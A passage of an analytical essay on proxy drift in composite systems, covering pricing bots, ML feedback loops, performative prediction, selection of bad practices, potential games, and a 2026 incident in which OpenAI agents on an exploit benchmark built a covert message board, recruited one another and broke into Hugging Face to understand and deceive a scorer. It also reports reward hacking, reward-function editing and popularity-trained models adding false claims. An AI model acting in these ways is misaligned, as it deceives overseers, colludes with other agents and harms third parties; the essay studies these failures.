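This kind of growth needs no intelligence. The biologist Michael Eisen recorded an example in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post archived in the AI Incident Database. A member of his laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

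Eisen watched the page and worked out how the two sellers of new copies set their prices. One, called profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times its rival's. Some hours later the other, bordeebook, set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Over a full round, each price changed by a factor of

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a round, and Eisen saw roughly one round a day. Starting from the first prices he recorded, ten rounds at this rate bring bordeebook's price to within $35 of its actual peak of $23,698,655.93. His figures also imply two rounds between the first two days he looked, so the programs may not always have run exactly one round a day.

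Nobody recorded the price at which the climb began. On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price fell to $106.23. If the climb had started at that price, it would have passed $1 million in the 39th round and reached the $1.73 million that Eisen first saw in about the 41st. Anyone checking the page would have seen two prices in a fixed ratio for more than a month, rising further and further from what a buyer would pay.

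Either rule makes sense if the rival's price is steady. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book, relied on its better reviews to attract a buyer, and needed the extra 27% to buy a copy from someone else. But each rule treated the other seller's price as fixed, although each price was set in response to the other.

Whether the prices rise or fall depends only on the product of the two factors. If profnath had undercut its rival by more than 21.3%, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen. If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's small margin, the product would have been 0.9983 × 0.9983 = 0.9966, and the prices would have halved about every 204 rounds. Neither program had a lower or upper limit, so the rules would have let the prices fall below the cost of the book.

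The case is a clear example of coupling but not quite proxy drift as defined here. The programs applied fixed formulas and did not search for settings that scored better, and the two rival sellers had no common designer whose goal they could drift from. Eisen and his acquaintances soon began to think about exploiting sellers whose prices they could predict to five digits, and Manheim mentions a suggestion in the post's comments that a buyer could trick such programs into offering a discount. Deliberately exploiting the accident in these ways would belong under adversarial optimisation.

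### Loops that pass through data

Eisen could work out the loop because both prices were on one page. Loops are harder to see in systems that learn, where one component often affects another by changing its training data. Sculley, Holt and colleagues described this problem from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They distinguish direct feedback loops, in which a model influences its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world.

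In Manheim's example of a direct feedback loop, a program predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents, the police send more patrols there, the patrols record more crime, and the program trains on the new records. Sculley and colleagues illustrate a hidden loop with a web page on which one program chooses products and another chooses reviews to go with them. If the product program improves, visitors click differently on the reviews, and the review program learns from those clicks. The two programs need not belong to the same company. A bug in one investment firm's model can change that firm's trades, and so the prices that another firm's model learns from.

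Feedback loops are especially hard to detect when the models change slowly or when nobody knows that a connection exists. Other teams often read a model's predictions from a log file without telling its owners, and their programs then depend on output that the owners feel free to change. Sculley and colleagues call these programs "undeclared consumers", and a diagram of the system would not show them.

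Improving one component can make the whole system worse if other components were tuned to its errors. Suppose the helpdesk has a program that estimates how long each ticket will take to solve, and it always overestimates by two days. The company has tuned the router to send a ticket to an engineer when the estimate is above five days, which works well because those tickets actually need more than three. Then someone corrects the estimates but leaves the router's limit at five. Tickets that need between three and five days now go to the answering agent, and the helpdesk performs worse even though its estimates are more accurate. Sculley and colleagues warn that when several models have learned to correct for one another's errors, the system can reach a deadlock in which improving any one of them makes the whole less accurate.

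"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" suggests weakening direct feedback loops by adding some randomness or by keeping part of the data out of the model's influence. The helpdesk could send a small random share of its tickets to engineers regardless of the router's score, and use the results to learn about tickets the router would not have sent them. This advice is plausible, but the paper collects warnings from practice and doesn't measure how often hidden loops occur or how much damage they do.

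### Forecasts that alter the traffic

Mathematicians call a prediction *performative* when it changes the outcome it predicts. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory from one learning program to several. In one of its examples, several navigation apps each forecast travel times and recommend routes, drivers act on the recommendations, and the resulting traffic depends on all the apps. When an app retrains, it fits its new model to data that all the apps' previous models helped produce.

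Whether retraining works can depend on the number of apps. Suppose a road has a balanced forecast, one that would be right if every app gave it. If the apps forecast a longer journey than this, drivers avoid the road and the real journey is shorter than the balanced forecast. Suppose the effect is 0.3 minutes per app for every minute by which the forecasts exceed the balanced one, and each app uses the time it last observed as its next forecast. The table shows how far the forecasts are from the balanced one, starting 10 minutes too high.

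| Round | Two apps | Four apps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0 | +10.0 |
| 1 | −6.0 | −12.0 |
| 2 | +3.6 | +14.4 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −17.3 |

With two apps the error shrinks by 40% a round, and with four it grows by 20%. The original two apps use the same rule in both cases, and it stops working because two more apps have adopted it.

Narang and colleagues prove a general version. Repeated retraining leads to a single resting point if ρ, the combined sensitivity of the learners, is below 1:

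ρ = √(Σ (βᵢγᵢ/α)²)

For each learner *i*, γᵢ measures how much its data change when everyone's models change, and βᵢ measures how much the slope of its loss (the penalty for errors) changes when its data change. The constant α measures how steeply losses rise away from the best model. Each round multiplies the distance to the resting point by at most ρ, so the distance is guaranteed to shrink if ρ is below 1. In the road example, ρ is 0.3 times the number of apps, so the guarantee covers three apps (0.9) but not four (1.2).

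A resting point can be a bad outcome. It is *performatively stable*, meaning that each learner's model is the best one for the data that the current models jointly produce. The apps could all perfectly forecast a traffic jam that their own recommendations had caused. Each app would then score very well on its proxy, forecast accuracy, while drivers sat in the jam. A learner that accounted for its own effect on the data might choose a different model, but ordinary retraining ignores that effect. Narang and colleagues leave open how far such resting points are from the best outcome for everyone.

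Smaller adjustments help, up to a point. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that move only part of the way towards a better model in each round. Several learners predict the same outcome, which shifts against their predictions in proportion to the sum of their individual influences. For hedge funds that predict prices, a fund's influence would be its capital.

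For any level of collective influence, the learners reach the stable point if their steps are small enough. But for any step size, enough collective influence makes the system chaotic in some settings. Nearly identical starting points can then lead to quite different histories, so nobody could predict the forecasts far ahead. A market could therefore become unstable as more funds entered it, even if every fund kept the cautious method that had worked before. A single learner with enough influence can have the same effect, so having few learners does not by itself prevent chaos.

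Piliouras and Yu's stable point also minimises the total prediction error, so in their model the learners lose accuracy only by failing to settle. This follows from their simple assumptions, which include linear models and squared errors, and need not hold elsewhere. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a looser definition of stability for several learners, which applies to the mix of all the combinations of models they have deployed over time rather than to one final combination. Learners can meet this definition while still changing their models, so it suits systems that never stop retraining but gives a weaker guarantee to anyone who needs steady forecasts.

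A traffic jam that every app has learned to predict is a candidate for proxy drift. It can persist for years, and retraining the apps for accuracy would not remove it. Swings and chaos don't count as proxy drift, because they have no consistent direction.

### Feedback without retraining

Language-model agents can form feedback loops even when nobody retrains them. An agent often receives the result of its last attempt as part of its next input, so it can adjust its behaviour within a single task. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) showed that this can be enough to produce specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but defeats its purpose. Researchers had earlier trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, and some of those models went on to edit their own reward function or alter a checklist to look more successful. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, public models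 trained to be honest and harmless, sometimes gamed tasks without training on tasks that rewarded cheating, after reflecting repeatedly on their earlier attempts. Both models are now old, and the result does not show how common the behaviour is in their successors.

A standard way to improve software now is to have an agent rewrite a program, run it, read the score and try again. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) examines thousands of such runs, with three leading models and five types of agent, on code for graphics processors and on general algorithms. The researchers hold back a set of realistic tasks for evaluating the code. They count it as reward hacking when an agent raises an easily computed score while performance under more realistic evaluation stays the same or gets worse. The job-queue experiment lacked this separate measure, without which an observer can't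 tell whether the program itself has improved.

Because such loops are possible, comparing the helpdesk with a second one that has no retraining job is a weaker test. If the answering agent can look up its past replies and their star ratings before it writes a new one, it could become warmer and more confident from week to week in both helpdesks, with no change to the model. The company would find no difference between them and might conclude that feedback was not to blame. It would need a third helpdesk that has no retraining job and whose answering agent cannot see its old ratings.

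## Selection and imitation among components

In the feedback loops described so far, components change by learning from new data or from their own earlier results. A population of components can also change without any individual member changing. If a designer repeatedly copies the members that score well and discards the rest, the high scorers' behaviours become more common, including unintended ones.

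In the helpdesk example, this could happen as follows:

1. The company runs 100 versions of the answering agent, each with slightly different written instructions. By chance, one version often tells customers that a problem is fixed when it isn't.
2. Customers give this version 4.5 stars on average and the other 99 versions 4.2.
3. At the end of the month, the company replaces all 100 with copies, and each version gets copies in proportion to its rating.
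4. The company repeats this every month.

Each round multiplies the ratio of overclaiming to honest versions by 4.5/4.2, or about 1.07. Starting from 1 to 99, overclaiming versions become the majority after 67 months. The company could unintentionally speed this up by replacing the 20 lowest-rated versions each month with copies of the 20 highest-rated. The number of overclaiming versions would then go from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 52, making them the majority after six months.

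No version became less honest in either case. The average changed because overclaiming went with high ratings, and any other habit that went with high ratings would spread in the same way. If the overclaiming version also ended its replies with a joke, for example, that habit would spread through the helpdesk too.

### Laboratories that compete on publications

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath applied this idea to science in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). In their model, laboratories compete on how much they publish, and research methods pass from successful laboratories to new ones. The central assumption is that there are always some methods that raise output but reduce rigour. According to Braganza's summary in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), less rigorous methods come to dominate under most plausible conditions.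 The model does not assume that any scientist cheats or changes methods to get ahead.

Invented figures illustrate how strong this pressure can be. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true and laboratories publish only positive results. A careful laboratory tests 10 hypotheses a year, detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. A hasty laboratory tests 12, detects 60% and wrongly confirms 20%.

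| Laboratory | True findings a year | False findings a year | Publications a year | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 36% |
| Hasty | 0.72 | 2.16 | 2.88 | 75% |

The hasty laboratory discovers less but publishes 2.3 times as much. If laboratories train successors in proportion to their publications, hasty laboratories grow from 1 in 100 to a majority in six generations.

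Nobody in Smaldino and McElreath's model can notice that research is getting worse and do something about it. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that they may have left out opposing forces, such as scientists' wish to do good work.

### What can stop the decline

Braganza built a model that includes this wish. It has 100 agents, which could stand for scientists or companies, and each has a *practice*, a way of working that others can learn. An angle θ describes the practice. At θ = 0 the agent works purely for the proxy, and at θ = γ purely for the goal, where γ is the angle between the two. An effort of *e* then produces:

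proxy score = *e* × cos θ

goal value = *e* × cos(γ − θ)

As in Karwowski and colleagues' geometry, a smaller angle γ between proxy and goal means a better proxy. At γ = 45°, 10 units of effort aimed only at the proxy still produce 7.1 units of goal value. At γ = 90° they produce none, and at γ = 120° they reduce goal value by 5 units.

In each round, agents first choose how hard to work. They gain from a proxy score above a threshold and lose more than twice as much from an equal shortfall. Effort *e* reduces their payoff by *e*²/*t*, where *t* is their talent. They may also value the goal itself, with strength *g*. In the selection step that follows, newcomers may replace agents below the threshold. Each newcomer copies the practice of a randomly chosen winner, with a small random change. The intensity of competition is the share of agents below the threshold.

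Braganza first ran the model for 100 rounds with γ = 45° and *g* = 0. Average practice moved towards the proxy, faster when competition was more intense. Competition also made agents work harder, up to a point. Both proxy score and goal value peaked when about 60% of agents were below the threshold, because many gave up under more intense competition. The most goal-oriented agents tended to give up first. A goal-oriented agent needs 1.41 times as much effort as a proxy-oriented one to reach the same proxy score, and its effort penalty is twice as large. As a result, some talented agents lost the competition while contributing more to the goal than many winners.

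Next, Braganza set *g* to 1 and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. Average practice still moved towards the proxy but stopped short of it. The intensity of competition affected how quickly practice reached the stopping point, but the stopping point itself stayed about the same. Braganza calls this state *lock-in*, in which the agents value the goal and know they contribute little to it, but the practices don't change.

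A simplified version of the model shows why the decline stops. Suppose each point of proxy score is worth a fixed amount *s* to the agent. The agent then does best with an effort of

*e* = (*t*/2) × (*g* cos(γ − θ) + *s* cos θ)

Selection favours the practice with the highest proxy score, *e* × cos θ. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

tan 2θ = *g* sin γ / (*s* + *g* cos γ)

With γ = 45° and *g* = *s* = 1, the favoured practice is at 11.25°. An agent at 0° gets more proxy score from each unit of effort, but it cares less about its work and so puts in less effort. With a talent of 10, it scores 8.54, while an agent at 11.25° scores 8.89. Selection therefore favours the extra effort that comes from caring about the goal, even though it does not act on the goal directly.

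In a variation, Braganza let agents choose their practices as well as their effort. In the simplified version, they would pick the angle where tan θ, instead of tan 2θ, equals the right-hand side. That angle is 22.5°, exactly twice as far from the proxy as under selection. The full simulation also gave about twice the angle, so letting agents choose their practices protected the goal better than leaving the choice to selection.

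So the strength of the agents' own motivation and the quality of the proxy determine how far practices decline. When *g* = 0, the formula gives an angle of 0 for any informative proxy, as in Smaldino and McElreath's result. A program trained only on its local score has *g* = 0.

Braganza's model also has gaps. It assumes that the strength *g* is the same for everyone and never wears off, and that nobody later detects and removes bad practices. In the model, when the proxy is bad enough (γ above 90°), agents who care about the goal can have lower proxy scores, so a manager who trusted the proxy would conclude that their motivation was a problem.

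### Models that compete for an audience

A language model trained to be honest may have something that works like *g*, in that its earlier training and its instructions pull it towards the truth whatever an audience prefers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how much of this pull remains when training rewards popularity. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social-media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful and keep to the facts provided.

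The model wrote competing messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose between two messages. The researchers trained the model on the message the majority chose and the reasoning that had led to it, and discarded the other. They then tested the trained model on 1,024 new items. GPT-4o compared each message with its source and looked for false or harmful content.

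The table shows the results of this training. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
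| Social media, Qwen | +5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. A second training method, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments, produced similar results. With it, Qwen's gain on social media rose to 7.51 points, and the share of its posts with false claims reached 4.79%. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Under both methods, both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in posts.

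El and Zou call the trade-off of alignment for competitive success "Moloch's Bargain". In their summary, they emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation on social media, but most of the absolute changes are small. Qwen's increase in misleading sales pitches, for example, was about five or six pitches in 1,024. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. In the sales task, the model whose sales barely rose had the larger increase in false claims, so the rise in deception cannot be explained simply as a trade-off for higher sales.

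The simulated audience is a more serious limitation. Its members could not check claims against the product or discover after buying a watch case sold as silicone that it was made of something else. Real customers know more and can punish a seller who misleads them, which might reduce the advantage of false claims. A language model playing a customer may also be biased towards text written in its own style.

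El and Zou tested one combination on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred a pitch from the Llama model trained by the second method 56.2% of the time, close to the figure with the simulated audience. The gain in appeal carried over to people, but they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. The test does not show how they would respond if they discovered that a claim was false.

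The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles covering traits such as age and income, the gains were similar or larger. Misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased by almost a fifth on average, but false claims in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Companies that trained on different audiences could therefore end up with different faults.

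This experiment is better evidence of proxy drift than experiments in which agents only receive instructions, because training on a score moved behaviour in a mostly consistent direction. It is weaker evidence of the "race to the bottom" between competitors that El and Zou warn about. The messages that competed during training came from the same model, and each model made only one pass through the training data. No rival seller responded to the new pitches, so the experiment cannot show whether false claims would keep increasing over many rounds or level off as practices do in Braganza's model.

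### How imitation spreads a behaviour

Components can also copy one another directly, without a designer who keeps some and removes others. In the 1970s, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a simple model in which each person joins an activity once enough others have. Suppose ten answering agents can read one another's records, and each adopts a dishonest shortcut once the number of others using it reaches that agent's threshold. If the thresholds run from 0 to 9, the first agent starts, the second follows, and eventually all ten use the shortcut. If the agent with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first agent would ever use it. Changing one agent's threshold can therefore determine whether the group looks corrupt or almost entirely honest, even if the other nine agents stay the same.

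Copies of one model probably have similar thresholds. If every agent had a threshold of 3, none would imitate a behaviour until three agents had started it for other reasons, and then all the rest would follow at once.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an AI agent can exploit software flaws. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. Some found a way to leave messages for one another, and a group of them went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

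METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with an investigator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model. In a short summary of the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for about 5% of the activity.

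Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, the share taking part in it rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day, after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

The accounts differ on the motive. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They already knew how to produce the flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had found each flag in the intended way. They hoped data from other test runs would show them how to deceive it. Greenblatt likewise lists learning about the scorer as the most common reason for joining, along with others such as getting solutions to particular tasks and gaining access to shared resources.

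OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead calls attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver". It adds that reasoning about the scorer led many agents to continue the attack days after they had found the right flag. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the group as focused on getting the answers to its tests.

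METR's account of the motive during the attack is probably the more reliable one, because its investigators examined the reasoning recorded in about 1,300 transcripts. But they had only six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. The search for solutions may also explain how the agents came to Hugging Face in the first place. On either account, the agents were seeking a higher score and did not get one. They spent days optimising for a check on how they had found their flags, which existed only in a paper and was not part of OpenAI's version of the scorer. The agents that had the right flag could have submitted it and received full marks.

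### A new aim, or the same aim in many agents

In one reading of the incident, the group acquired an aim that its members had lacked, though whether a group can strictly have a goal is a separate question. Each agent had its own task, but some abandoned theirs to look for information or access that would help the others. One wrote in its reasoning, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only benefit the group. The group also had organisers. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

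Anderson reports that some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI describes another case, in which an agent paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A second agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

The other reading is that each agent was already seeking a higher score by any available means, and the group only made this easier. The agents on the board were not a typical sample. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident. Anderson concedes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have brought together agents that were stuck, persistent and willing to break rules, without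 changing what any of them was trying to do.

The habits also seem to predate the July test. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then rewarded the cheating, which OpenAI says may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test. This is the kind of selection described at the start of this section, with the training reward as the proxy.

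Even the rapid rise in participation is consistent with both explanations. Agents may have joined because others were joining, or because the discovery made the attack look useful to all of them at once. The experiments in which agents risked their own tasks are harder to explain by self-interest alone. But the organisers looked for agents with little working time left, and one recruiter told an agent that had already seen a flag obtained by cheating that it would fail anyway and so had nothing to lose. An agent that believed this gave up little by helping.

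The evidence suggests that the aim of beating the scorer came from the individual agents, and that the group changed what they were willing to do to achieve it. The group gave them methods a single agent could hardly have developed, and persuaded some to put other agents' scores before their own. OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication partly to earlier training in which agents worked together legitimately, so the readiness to cooperate may also have come from individual training.

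OpenAI could test this in a sealed simulation by giving a copy of the message board to agents whose tasks are solvable. These agents would have no need to cheat, so if they joined the attack anyway, the group's influence would be the likely cause. If they ignored the board, the second reading would be better supported.

### Would such groups become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. He gives three reasons but concedes that the incident offers only mixed evidence for the claim.

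Anderson begins with how groups form. He argues that an ambitious goal needs more resources, so an agent pursuing one is more likely to fail alone and look for help. In the Hugging Face incident, agents did mainly seek out others after getting stuck, but they were stuck because many of the tasks were impossible, which has little to do with ambition. Anderson expects that as agents become more capable, the ones with the most ambitious goals will get stuck most often. This may be true of difficult tasks, but a more capable agent will get just as stuck on a task that has no solution.

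Anderson's next argument, which he calls more speculative, is about drift within a group. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, ambitious goals will give them more reason to seek influence over others, so those goals should spread furthest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are not evidence for this, because by his own account their goal stayed modest. He also says it is unclear whether an ambitious goal spreads more readily after accounting for the number of attempts to spread it. For example, if an agent with an ambitious goal tries to recruit ten others and succeeds 5% of the time, it gains 0.5 followers on average. An agent with a modest goal that tries four and succeeds 20% of the time gains 0.8, so the modest goal spreads faster despite fewer attempts. Anderson also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently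 easy to prevent.

Finally, he argues that anything that breaks up groups will leave the ones that are most persistent and hardest to detect, and he expects these to be more ambitious too. His example is an earlier message board that OpenAI unknowingly erased a few days before the attack, when it rebuilt the system that held it. Agents later set up a new one.

This example is weak evidence for selection among groups. Selection needs something that passes from the survivors to their successors, but the rebuilding had erased all the messages. The agents in the July test had to discover the method again, so it probably persisted because of a tendency of the model, not the goal of a particular group. Persistence is also different from ambition, since a group can be very persistent in trying to pass a test.

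Training could provide the missing inheritance. Anderson points out that developers will almost certainly train future models on reports of the incident, and that at least some OpenAI models encountered the message boards during training. He does not expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the tendency to form such groups from one generation of models to the next.

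## When the composite behaves as if it had a goal of its own

Whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a common aim depends partly on what it takes for a group to have one. Economists can make this question precise for markets by writing down what each firm maximises and then calculating what the whole market does.

A monopolist maximises its profit. In a competitive industry, each firm pursues only its own profit, but the market behaves as if somebody were maximising social welfare. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, derived the conditions under which the firms in an oligopoly, a market with a few firms that respond to one another, behave exactly as if a single agent were maximising a "fictitious" function.

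### Two firms and the function they climb

Suppose two firms make the same product. Firm 1 makes *q*₁ units and firm 2 makes *q*₂, which is *Q* units in total, and each unit sells for 12 − *Q* more than it costs to make. Firm 1's profit is

*q*₁ × (12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)

An extra unit from firm 1 earns the margin of 12 − *Q*, but it also lowers the margin on the *q*₁ units the firm already sells. Firm 1 therefore expands until 12 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ = 0, and firm 2 expands until 12 − 2*q*₂ − *q*₁ = 0. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 4 units, so the market settles at *Q* = 8.

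Now consider this function of the two outputs:

*F* = 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 − (*q*₁² + *q*₂²)/2

When firm 1 expands, *F* changes at a rate of 12 − *Q* − *q*₁, or 12 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂, which is also the rate at which firm 1's profit changes. The same holds for firm 2. So when either firm raises its own profit by changing its output, *F* rises by the same amount, and the firms stop adjusting when *F* is at its highest.

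No one, including the two firms, has any reason to want a high *F*. It equals the firms' joint profit plus *q*₁*q*₂. It also equals welfare minus (*q*₁² + *q*₂²)/2, where welfare is the firms' profits plus what buyers gain by paying less than the product is worth to them. Joint profit is highest at *Q* = 6 and welfare at *Q* = 12.

In the table below, the firms start at the outputs that maximise joint profit, then take turns choosing the output that maximises their own profit.

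| Step | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Joint profit | Welfare | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 36.00 | 54.00 | 45.00 |
| Firm 1 moves | 4.5 | 3 | 33.75 | 61.88 | 47.25 |
| Firm 2 moves | 4.5 | 3.75 | 30.94 | 64.97 | 47.81 |
| Firm 1 moves | 4.125 | 3.75 | 32.48 | 63.49 | 47.95 |
| Eventually | 4 | 4 | 32.00 | 64.00 | 48.00 |

Joint profit and welfare go up at some steps and down at others, while only *F* rises at every step. Game theorists call this a *potential game*, a class that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996, and *F* is its potential function.

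The same formula covers both of the simpler markets that Slade started from. With one firm, *F* is that firm's profit. With many firms, each produces so little that the subtracted squares nearly vanish, and *F* approaches welfare. Nine firms would each produce 1.2 units and reach a welfare of 71.28, out of a possible 72.

Slade also found that a resting point which is not a maximum of the function is generally unstable. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two components choose *x* and *y*, and both act to minimise the product *xy*. At *x* = *y* = 0, neither can lower the product by moving alone. But if a disturbance moves them to 0.1 and −0.1, each can lower it by moving further from 0, and they never return.

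Whether it is good or bad for the two firms to maximise *F* depends on who designed the market. An owner of both firms who paid each manager according to the profit of that manager's firm would earn 32 instead of 36, which would fit the definition of proxy drift. A regulator who wanted to maximise welfare would get 64, which is below the maximum of 72 but above the 54 that would result if a joint owner maximised profit.

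### Composites that maximise nothing

A potential function exists only if the components' effects on each other are symmetric. In the example, each extra unit from firm 2 lowers by 1 what firm 1 gains from making one more unit, and each extra unit from firm 1 does the same to firm 2. These effects must be equal if both firms climb the same smooth function, because the effect of *q*₂ on the function's slope in *q*₁ always equals the effect of *q*₁ on its slope in *q*₂.

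Monderer and Shapley's slightly looser definition gives each component a positive weight, so the potential function may rise by a fixed multiple of that component's gain. This helps when scores come in different units, such as minutes of queueing and star ratings. For two components with constant cross-effects, suitable weights exist whenever the two effects have the same sign. With three or more components, one set of weights must work for every pair, so potential functions become rarer as systems grow.

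In the helpdesk, both cross-effects are probably positive. Confident replies earn more extra stars when the router sends the answering agent more hard tickets, because more of the customers can't yet tell whether the advice works. More confident replies also make customers give up sooner, so the router gains more by sending hard tickets to that agent. The pair may well have an as-if objective that would rise with the number of hard tickets that get a confident, useless answer.

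Opposite signs give a different result. Suppose the company adds a detector for insincere replies and scores the answering agent on getting past it. Let *x* be the style of the replies, from terse (negative) to gushing (positive), and *y* the style the detector looks for. In the simplest version, the detector tries to raise *xy*, which is positive when the two styles match, and the agent tries to lower it.

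If replies are gushing, the detector learns to look for gushing replies. The agent then becomes terse, the detector learns to look for terse replies, and the agent becomes gushing again. If both adjust smoothly and at the same speed, the point (*x*, *y*) moves round a circle for ever. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) explains such cycles with a conservation law. Here *x*² + *y*² stays constant, as the total energy of a frictionless pendulum does.

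No function can rise all the way round the loop, because the system returns to its starting point and the function would have to be higher there than it was before. This composite therefore has no as-if objective of the kind the two firms have. If the components move in separate steps of size *h*, each step multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + *h*²). With *h* = 0.1, the swings are 64% wider after 100 steps.

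Letcher and colleagues treat such systems as a practical problem, because developers often train networks against each other. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one program makes images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. They point out that neither program's score is a useful guide to how good the images are.

Most systems lie between the two firms and the detector. To describe them, Letcher and colleagues list every component's effect on every other in a square table called the Jacobian. Any such table is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. If the effects between two components are 3 and 1, the symmetric part contains their average, 2, in both positions, and the antisymmetric part contains the remainders, +1 and −1. A game whose table is symmetric everywhere has a potential function, and one whose table is antisymmetric everywhere conserves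 a quantity, as in the detector example.

*On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) reports that not every composite is the sum of one game that climbs a function and another that goes round in circles. The table can always be split at each point, but the pieces from different points may not fit together into two games. They do fit if the cross-effects are the same everywhere, as in the examples here. A comparable split also exists for games where each player has a finite number of options.

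Components with opposed objectives don't necessarily cycle, either. In another of Letcher and colleagues' examples, one component controls *x* and minimises *x*² + *y*², while the other controls *y* and maximises it. Their objectives conflict completely, but neither component's choice affects what the other should do. The first moves *x* to zero, and the second makes *y* as large as it can. Both lower the same potential function, *x*² − *y*², the first by moving *x* and the second by moving *y*.

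A system can even settle without having a potential function. If the agent and the detector also tended somewhat to return to a neutral style, the circle would become a spiral that ends at the centre. It would then be true that the system maximises its closeness to the centre, but this would only restate where the system ends up.

### What a goal should predict

The two firms show why restating the resting point isn't enough. Their outputs maximise *F*, but they also maximise −(*q*₁ − 4)² − (*q*₂ − 4)², which is highest when each firm makes 4 units. As long as nothing changes, the two descriptions fit equally well.

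If the government taxes each unit by 3, the margin becomes 9 − *Q*. *F*, with 9 in place of 12, is then highest at 3 units each, which is what the firms will choose. The rival description still predicts 4 units each. By the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, in which a system should respond when the effects of its actions change, *F* is the better account of the market's behaviour.

*F* also predicts how the market responds to a disturbance. If a strike cuts firm 2's output from 4 units to 1, firm 1 does best by raising its own from 4 to 5.5, which makes up half of the loss. When the strike ends, both return to 4. A person who saw only the total output might think a planner was defending a target, but firm 1 is only responding to the higher price.

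MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea of predictive value into a number. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

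1. Choose a decision (which way the mouse moves) and a possible goal (getting the cheese).
2. For every level of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and how good the mouse is at reaching it.
3. Pick the one that best predicts the mouse's actual moves. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each move, here −0.50.
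4. Subtract the score of a coin toss, −0.69.

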